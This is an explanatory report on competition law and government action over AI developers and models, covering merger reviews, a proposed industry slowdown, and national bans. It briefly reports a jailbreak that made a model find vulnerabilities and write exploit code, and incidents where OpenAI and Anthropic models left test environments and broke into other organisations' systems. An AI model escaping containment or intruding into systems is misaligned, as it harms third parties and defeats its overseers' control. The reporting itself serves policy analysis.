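| Germany | Probably a merger in 2019, but OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany | A merger, but Inflection had no substantial business in Germany |
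| US | Study without a ruling | Reported FTC inquiry, but no lawsuit |

Only one of these eight results is a judgment about competition. The other authorities might have approved the deals too, but nobody can tell from their decisions. In GE/Honeywell, by contrast, the US and EU authorities examined the same merger and published opposing reasons.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

The CMA also looked at both of Anthropic's large investors in 2024 and found that it could not review either deal, for different reasons.

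Amazon had invested $4 billion and become Anthropic's main cloud provider. In September the CMA decided that Anthropic's British sales and the two companies' combined share of any relevant British market were too small for a review. It therefore did not need to say whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. Amazon doubled its investment to $8 billion two months later.

Google had agreed to invest about $2 billion in Anthropic and also sold it cloud services. In November the CMA decided that this did not give Google material influence over Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's €15 million investment in Mistral, which would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares.

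Authorities can judge a small stake fairly easily, but the decision about Amazon's investment in Anthropic depended on how much Anthropic was selling in the UK at the time. If an authority waits until a start-up earns money, it may find that the investor gained its influence years earlier, as the CMA and the Bundeskartellamt found with Microsoft and OpenAI.

### When an authority may review a deal

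An authority normally has to answer these questions before it can ask whether a deal harms competition:

1. Has one company gained enough influence over the other for the deal to count as a merger?
2. Are the companies large enough, or active enough in the country, to meet the thresholds?
3. If they are not, can the authority use some other power to review the deal?

Most countries, like the EU, set their merger review thresholds in turnover, or annual sales. This works badly for AI start-ups, which can be worth billions before they sell much. Germany responded in 2017 with a threshold based on price, which lets the Bundeskartellamt review a deal worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in Germany. Inflection met the price condition but did not have substantial operations in Germany.

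The UK has a more flexible rule. The CMA can review a merger that meets a turnover threshold, which Parliament raised from £70 million to £100 million in January 2025, or one that gives the companies at least 25% of the supply of some product in the UK. The CMA has wide discretion in defining that product, so it could review a deal involving a company as small as Inflection. Since January 2025 it can also review a deal if one company has at least a third of a British market and £350 million in British sales, even if the other company is not a competitor. Amazon and Microsoft each have around 30 to 40% of the British cloud market, so the CMA might now be able to review a new investment like Amazon's in Anthropic if it gave the investor material influence.

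American companies must report most acquisitions worth more than about $130 million before completing them, but the FTC and the Justice Department can also sue over smaller ones. The agencies rarely lack jurisdiction and instead run into difficulty in court, as with Activision.

### Illumina/Grail and the power to call in small deals

Article 22 of the EU merger regulation lets a member state refer a merger to the European Commission even if the merger falls below the EU thresholds. The merger must affect trade between member states and threaten competition in the state that refers it. Governments wrote the rule in 1989 partly for countries like the Netherlands that then had no merger control of their own.

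For years the Commission discouraged member states from referring deals that they could not review themselves. It reversed this policy in 2021 to catch "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a start-up before it can become a serious competitor. The test case was Illumina's 2020 agreement to buy Grail for about $8 billion. Illumina is an American maker of DNA sequencing machines, and Grail was developing a blood test for cancer and had no sales in Europe. France referred the deal, and five other countries joined the request.

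Illumina completed its purchase of Grail without waiting for the Commission's decision. The Commission prohibited the purchase in 2022, fined Illumina €432 million for going ahead, and ordered it to sell Grail. In September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no power to take these decisions, because a national authority cannot refer a merger that its own law does not allow it to review. Companies must be able to work out in advance which authorities they need to ask. The Commission withdrew its decisions and the fine. Illumina had already separated from Grail in June 2024, after the FTC also ordered it to sell the company.

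This judgment ended the EU's review of Inflection. Seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case, but they withdrew their requests after the Court ruled, and the Commission dropped it two weeks later. The Commission still said the deal was a merger, which may discourage companies from assuming they can avoid review by hiring a team.

The Court's ruling still lets member states refer a deal to the Commission if their own law allows them to review it. At least eight, including Italy, Denmark, Ireland and Sweden, can do this for deals below the usual thresholds because they have call-in powers, which allow their authorities to demand a review if a deal seems to threaten competition.

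In October 2024, Italy asked the European Commission to review Nvidia's planned purchase of Run:ai, although Run:ai had almost no sales in Italy. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI models, and Run:ai is an Israeli company whose software divides work among such chips. The Commission accepted the case and approved the purchase without conditions in December, because customers could choose other software and Nvidia had little to gain from making its chips work badly with those alternatives.

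Although Nvidia had its approval, it went to the EU's General Court to challenge the Commission's right to review the deal. Companies cannot easily predict when an authority will use a discretionary power, and Nvidia says this creates the same uncertainty that the Court of Justice rejected in Illumina. The General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will lose its main way of reviewing purchases of young AI companies. Member states could still review them separately under national law, which would make conflicting decisions more likely.

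Authorities can also challenge a deal after it is complete. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case involving the French company Towercast, that a purchase by an already dominant company can be an abuse of its position even if the deal was below every threshold. This could apply to Nvidia, but an authority would have to prove both dominance and abuse, and it would be trying to undo a completed purchase.

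### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B* reports that Nvidia agreed in 2026 to pay about $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website where developers publish AI models and data for others to download. The two companies do not compete much, so any harm would come from Nvidia using the site to favour its own chips. The European Commission had a similar worry about avionics when GE tried to buy Honeywell.

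The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Reuters relied on two people familiar with the matter, and CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not what officials were asking, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). Nvidia says that Hugging Face will keep working with other chip and cloud companies. The department has also been investigating Nvidia's wider business practices for years, and Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, describes the two inquiries as running side by side.

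The EU's position is less clear. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, wrote on 1 December that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic were investigating the risk of monopolies in key parts of the AI industry. Neither side had announced a decision on Hugging Face. Hugging Face probably sells too little in Europe to meet the EU thresholds. If so, the Commission would need a referral from a member state that can review the deal itself, and the Run:ai ruling could decide whether a call-in power is enough for such a referral.

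The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also sees the main danger in the supply of chips, power and construction. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August he called competition among language model developers "pretty ferocious". A month later, the heads of the leading developers said they wanted to slow that competition down.

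### The proposal to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called on the industry to slow the development of more capable models. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. He also wanted developers to let independent evaluators check their safety work from inside their offices. Evaluators at Anthropic would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

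Amodei knew that antitrust law was an obstacle. He wrote that governments did not have to take part in the companies' discussions, but that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

The other companies answered within a day. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

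On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which they say broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want an injunction and damages of three times their losses. They hope to represent all paying subscribers, but the court had not certified any class by early October, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

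The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the companies' public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety worries are fake. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption. This is sensible, since US courts protect joint lobbying even when competitors want a law that would reduce competition.

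The plaintiffs' harder task is to prove an agreement. Competitors may lawfully do the same thing if each decides alone, and a company that gives evaluators access because Anthropic did may be copying a good idea. The public remarks also contain no schedule, no limit on how capable a model may be and no penalty for a company that does not comply. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs most because it shows that the companies had been in contact, but he did not say that they had agreed on a pace.

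### How officials reacted

Ferguson was the first senior US competition official to comment. On 15 September he said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He thought they wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and that the president would set AI policy (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

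President Trump then rejected the calls for regulation and said that efforts to limit AI were part of a "conspiracy". The companies still approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay.

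European officials are divided. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission president said on 16 September that the EU would bring developers together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace frontier AI development. The EU's antitrust chief, however, thinks competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The same article reports that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, a position more open to such collaborations than Ferguson's remarks suggested.

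Whether competition reduces risk depends on what companies compete over. If customers avoid unsafe products, companies benefit from being cautious, and a market with many developers depends less on the judgment of any one of them. If customers mostly choose the most capable model, each company has a reason to cut testing short. Amodei's proposal assumes that the pressure to cut testing short is stronger, at least for dangers to people who are not customers.

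### One agreement under two laws

Both the US and the EU have acted against competitors who agreed to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled and promised to stop. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The technology delayed in those cases would have protected the public, whereas the AI developers argue that delay itself would protect the public. US and EU law treat that argument differently.

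US courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, outright and judge most others under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, for example through a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way.

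In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court limited which benefits can justify restricting competition. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with clients until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The justices rejected this defence without deciding whether it was true. They held that Congress had chosen competition, so a company cannot defend itself by arguing that "competition itself is unreasonable", and anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in some industry has to persuade Congress.

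A US court would therefore probably reject developers' argument that they had slowed down because racing was dangerous. They would have a better chance of defending an agreement on common safety tests, since they could argue that customers need reliable information to compare products.

The EU treaty also forbids agreements that restrict competition, and Article 101(1) lists limits on "technical development" among its examples. But Article 101(3) allows such an agreement if the companies can prove four things:

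- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
- The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The Commission has accepted benefits to society under this article. In 1999 it allowed washing machine makers with more than 90% of the European market to stop selling their least efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefits were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers.

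A general agreement to slow down would still be hard to justify under Article 101(3). It would reduce technical progress in the ordinary sense, so the developers would have to show that preventing accidents is worth more. They would also have to explain why each of them could not slow down alone, or why a law would not work. The condition about remaining competition is probably the easiest to meet. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. But if the other developers kept going at full speed, the agreement might not make anybody safer. It would need to include nearly all the leading developers to do that, which would make it hardest to justify.

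The same agreement could be lawful in Europe and unlawful in the United States. If the leading developers agreed not to release a model until it had passed a joint test for dangerous abilities, and this delayed releases by several months, they might satisfy the European Commission by showing that users and the public gained more than they lost. In the United States, the delay would be a restriction on competition, and the developers could not justify it by arguing that faster competition was too dangerous.

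Conversely, if Congress granted an exemption, the agreement would be legal in the United States, but the Commission could still pursue it because of its effects in Europe. The exemption would be no defence, for the same reason that the British reinsurers could not rely on British law in the 1993 Supreme Court case.

European companies would have some reason to complain. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) report in *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* that Mistral and others accuse their US rivals of using safety arguments to entrench their dominance.

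Constantin slightly overstates the problem in arguing that the developers have nobody to ask in Europe. Until 2004 companies could apply to the Commission for an individual exemption. Now they have to judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions, and the only official guidance that protects joint standards is about sustainability. But the Commission can still declare, on its own initiative, that an agreement does not break Article 101, although it did not use this power in its first twenty years. It can also answer a new legal question with an informal guidance letter, and it published its first two in 2025.

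### Whether to grant an exemption

Supporters of an antitrust exemption argue that if a developer slows down alone, it loses customers and staff to companies that do not, so it will slow down only if the others do too. Antitrust law makes it risky even to discuss slowing down together, especially when private plaintiffs can claim triple damages. The risk may also put companies off harmless cooperation, such as warning each other about a dangerous behaviour in their models.

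Opponents question either the motive or the method. Critics told NPR that a slowdown could consolidate the power of the largest companies while others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer in *Buist*, accepts that AI could become uncontrollable but thinks private agreements between profit-making companies are the wrong way to prevent it.

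Many antitrust specialists take a position in between. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, asked a group of them whether safety cooperation needs an antitrust exemption and collected their answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most said no but thought official guidance would help. One pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that developers had already shown they could not be trusted to protect the public. A third objected to asking agencies to weigh safety against competition at all, and cited *Professional Engineers*. Only one or so was open to a formal exemption.

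Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that developers already have more room to work together than the debate suggests. Under American law, companies can ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it intends to sue over a planned agreement. Joint research projects and standards bodies that register with the government face ordinary rather than triple damages. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can also sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and give the companies a defence against antitrust claims.

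The two sides are partly arguing about different requests. A waiver for conversations about safety would do little to protect the large companies from competition, but it would not let them agree on a pace of development either. An exemption for a coordinated slowdown would allow that, and Ferguson's objection applies fully to it. Guidance would suit the smaller request, but a business review letter binds only the Justice Department, so it would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing. The Chamber's experts did not dwell on this limitation.

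## What governments have decided about AI models

Competition authorities often found that they had no power to review an AI partnership. Authorities responsible for privacy, harmful content or exports have found it easier to act on the models themselves, and some have cut off access to a model within days of learning about a problem. Other governments with much the same information usually did less, or nothing.

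### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in the four-month-old ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and found that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no apparent legal basis for training its models on that data, and did not check users' ages. It issued the order as an emergency measure, so OpenAI had to comply before it could argue its case.

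OpenAI blocked Italian users after an order from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. The Garante then listed the changes it wanted, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI offered the form to everyone in Europe, so the Italian order also changed the service in countries whose authorities had not ordered any changes.

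Every EU country applies the GDPR, but no other authority blocked ChatGPT. The French and Spanish authorities looked into complaints or opened inquiries, and Ireland's data protection commissioner, Helen Dixon, warned against rushing into bans that might not survive a legal challenge. Each authority could act on its own because OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time. When a company has an EU office, the authority of that country normally takes the lead. In April 2023 the national authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, which published interim findings a year later but left the decisions to its members.

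The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy in the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, but by then OpenAI had made the changes the Garante wanted three years earlier, so the ruling did little to undo the effect of the block.

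### DeepSeek, 2025

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its free app soon topped the download charts in many countries. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company which data it collected and where it kept them. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. But the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and on 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, with no end date. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores.

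DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It admitted that it had neglected Korean privacy law, and on 15 February it removed the app from Korean app stores on the regulator's advice. People who already had the app could keep using it. In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent user data, including the text people typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and new downloads resumed on 28 April.

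Several governments banned DeepSeek only from their own devices. Taiwan, Australia, Texas and some US federal agencies did so within weeks of the launch, and the Czech Republic followed in July. They acted for security reasons, since Chinese law can require companies to hand data to the state. A government that bans an app from its staff's phones acts as an employer, so it does not have to show that the developer broke any law, and the public can still use the app. The British government left the choice to users. India's technology minister announced that Indian servers would host DeepSeek's models.

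None of these decisions restricted the model itself. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, and Microsoft and Amazon offered the model on their cloud services within days. The privacy authorities objected mainly to the app sending data to China, which does not happen when someone runs R1 on a computer in Milan or Seoul. An authority that considered R1's abilities dangerous would have had no comparable remedy, because the weights were already public.

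### Grok's sexualised images, 2026

Around the turn of the year, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok, made by Musk's AI company xAI, did so for images of real women and children. Governments responded at very different speeds:

| | Action | Timing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok | 10 January to 1 February |
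| Malaysia | Blocked Grok | 11 January, for nearly two weeks |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok | 15 January, for about a week |
| UK | Media regulator Ofcom investigated X; data protection authority investigated X and xAI | Opened 12 January and 3 February |
| EU | European Commission investigated X | Opened 26 January |
| US | Federal agencies kept using Grok; California investigated xAI | California acted in mid-January |

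The Asian regulators used their powers to block obscene content. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, described Southeast Asian states as moving from late adopters of such rules to early movers. xAI soon promised the Philippines a version without pornographic content, and Malaysia restored access once X confirmed new safeguards, as The Jakarta Post (2026) reported. All three governments lifted their blocks in return for promises, and Indonesia reserved the right to suspend Grok again.

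X also announced that it would block the creation of images of people in revealing clothes where such images are illegal, according to Newswav's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk's Grok AI after content changes*. The protection of someone in a photograph could therefore depend on where the person requesting the image was.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers only part of the problem. The Act, which Ofcom enforces, mainly applies to services where users share content with each other, search services, and pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could therefore investigate X, where the images spread, but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app. If a chatbot makes an image in a private conversation without searching the internet, the Act normally applies only when the image is pornographic, and then it requires age checks. The data protection authority could investigate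 both products, because privacy law applies to xAI's use of people's photographs in each.

Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* notes. It can also ask a court to block a site, but only in the most serious cases. In October it narrowed its inquiry to X's duties on illegal content and complaints handling, according to Digital Policy Alert, and nine months after opening the inquiry it had still not reached a decision. The European Commission's inquiry rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services.

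On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to its networks. Civilian agencies could already buy it under a federal contract. But these were purchasing decisions, and nobody in Washington ruled that the images were acceptable. Publishing such images of real people without consent has been a federal crime since 2025, and California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing them.

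### The US order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, who used it to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use either version without a licence.

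The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. They had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that made Fable identify software vulnerabilities and in one case write code to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about it. After a day of tense calls with Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that a White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

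The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday and gave it less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. The ban covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

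Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the company's later tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Nearly 80 security experts asked the government to lift the order because it took a good tool away from defenders while similar ones remained available. Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own safeguards, but the government published no evidence against its account. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a less sympathetic post on X, in which the security researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

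The Commerce Department relented in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts as more than 100 US companies and agencies. On 30 June it lifted the order completely, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick's letter, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes it, records that Anthropic had agreed to:

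- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity

Lutnick added that the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models, its threat reports before publication, and computing power for official tests.

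Anthropic trained a new filter that applies to every user. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. An American order therefore gave programmers in Brazil a stricter Fable in July than in June, although Brazil had not asked for any change.

### Whether using a model is an export

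Export law normally covers goods, software and technical knowledge that leave a country. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. It has often sent these letters to stop chip companies from selling to certain Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found no precedent for one that applied to all foreigners everywhere.

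Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes two main weaknesses in the order. Lutnick relied on a rule about military and intelligence users in a limited group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to a hospital in London. He also did not explain which military use Fable or Mythos would serve.

The larger difficulty is that a chatbot user receives very little of the technology. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country only if it amounts to a "release". Someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

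The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this to its models. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the US the machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though a skilled person can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

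Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, while a company called Legion Legaltech challenged it in court on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, so it is still uncertain whether the Commerce Department has the power it used. A developer that receives another such letter may have to decide within an hour or two whether to challenge it in court.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

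OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to start with customers the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked a developer to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI gave around 20 companies access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June. It had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The model became available to everyone on 9 July.

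No legal order required this delay. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission, but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was formally correct, since the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing. But the Commerce Department had just shut down the best product of OpenAI's main rival, so it is hard to say how voluntary OpenAI's agreement was. Foreign customers had nothing to appeal because the government had made no formal decision.

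### How other governments reacted

Foreign governments could do little about the June order except ask for access. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a Telegraph report that the British government spent a weekend lobbying the White House, and that a source close to Trump saw "zero chance" of an exemption. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but this gave the British government no say in what followed.

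The EU had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered it in early June, but the EU lost it within days. At the G7 summit in France that month, President Macron led talks on sharing the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset". An official of the United Arab Emirates wanted partners to help set such controls so that they would apply similar standards.

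Many politicians concluded that their countries needed their own models. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the risk of relying on one provider to the 2008 financial crisis. The order added to the case for existing plans, such as the EU's proposals on technological sovereignty and Britain's £500 million fund for its own AI companies.

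The EU did not soften its rules in return for access. *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2026) reports that when the order ended, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier looked forward to more talks with Anthropic but added that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". A month later, the EU's enforcement powers over the same companies took effect.

### The incidents of summer 2026 and the AI Office's first steps

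In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of three other organisations. The EU's AI Office was the first authority able to question both developers under a law written for general-purpose models.

The AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Those with the most advanced models had to answer additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then.

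OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), from Euronews. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests broadly covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

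The Commission was still assessing the answers in early December. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources, whom Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites. If they do, the AI Act gives the Commission a series of increasingly severe powers:

1. It can request information. A developer that refuses, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine.
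2. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can request that the developer meet its obligations or reduce a risk. To demand measures against a risk, it needs an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern about harm on a European scale.
4. It can request that the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The Act sets no separate test for this.
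5. It can fine the developer. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The AI Office has barely begun to use these enforcement steps, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to use every step, up to removing models from the market. They also want the EU to check developers' reports about themselves, because the strictest duties depend on them.

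Even a recall would apply only to the EU market, so OpenAI or Anthropic could keep selling the model elsewhere. The American order had much wider effects, although the Commerce Department took only hours to issue it.

The United States and the UK have no equivalent of the AI Office's request. The US executive order invites developers to submit models for testing before release, but it does not require them to explain an accident during their own tests. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The UK's AI Security Institute cannot demand documents. Neither country appears to have opened a public case against the two developers like the one the Commission is preparing.

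Prosecutors in both countries could in theory use the laws against hacking. But those laws punish people who intend to enter a computer without permission, so they fit badly when a company's software does so during a test that the company meant to contain. As a result, the US government has announced no similar action over models that entered other organisations' systems, although in June it shut down a model over a jailbreak that had caused no known harm.

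### Whether the AI Act covers testing

Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the AI Office has no power over them because the AI Act exempts research and testing before release. The text gives them a good case, since legislators explicitly named testing and wanted companies to be able to experiment without supervision.

The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The definition of such tests describes a deliberate trial of an AI system outside a laboratory to collect data on how it performs. The Commission would have to stretch that definition to apply it to a model that accidentally reached the internet during a test meant to be contained, even though the phrase "real-world conditions" seems to fit.

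The Commission has better arguments elsewhere in the Act. The developer of a released model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most powerful models, must assess and reduce the risks that come from developing the model as well as from selling or using it. It must also protect the model against security failures and report serious incidents. Rather than address the test itself, the Commission could therefore ask whether the company had properly assessed the risks of a model that it sells in Europe. Bloomberg's sources seem to have had a similar argument in mind when they suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

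If the developer was testing a model already on sale in the EU, the exemption gives little protection because it covers only the time before release. If the model was unreleased, the Commission would have to argue that the duty to assess risks starts during development. The Commission already reads the Act this way, since it expects developers to notify it of their most advanced models before release. The EU courts have not ruled on this reading.

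If the lawyers win, the EU will be able to rule on a model only after its release, even if the greatest danger comes earlier. The developer's home country would then be responsible for supervising tests before release, and the United States has made that supervision voluntary.

### Contradiction and silence

Two authorities contradict each other if both have examined the same question and reached opposite answers, as the US and the EU did on the GE-Honeywell merger. Very few decisions about AI models meet that standard. The clearest reversal happened within Italy, between the Garante and the court in Rome. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, the other European authorities had not concluded that it was lawful, and some were only beginning to look into it. The Indonesian, British and EU authorities all considered Grok's images a serious problem but disagreed about whether to block the service before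 investigating.

A government may stay silent for several reasons. Ofcom lacked the power to investigate the standalone Grok app, Ireland's data protection commissioner doubted that a quick ban would hold, and the US government had an interest in using American products. A developer cannot treat silence as permission, because another authority in the same country may act later, as Britain's data protection authority did with xAI. The difference between silence and permission matters less to users, who can lose access either way. British hospitals lost access to Fable in June although no British authority had objected to it.

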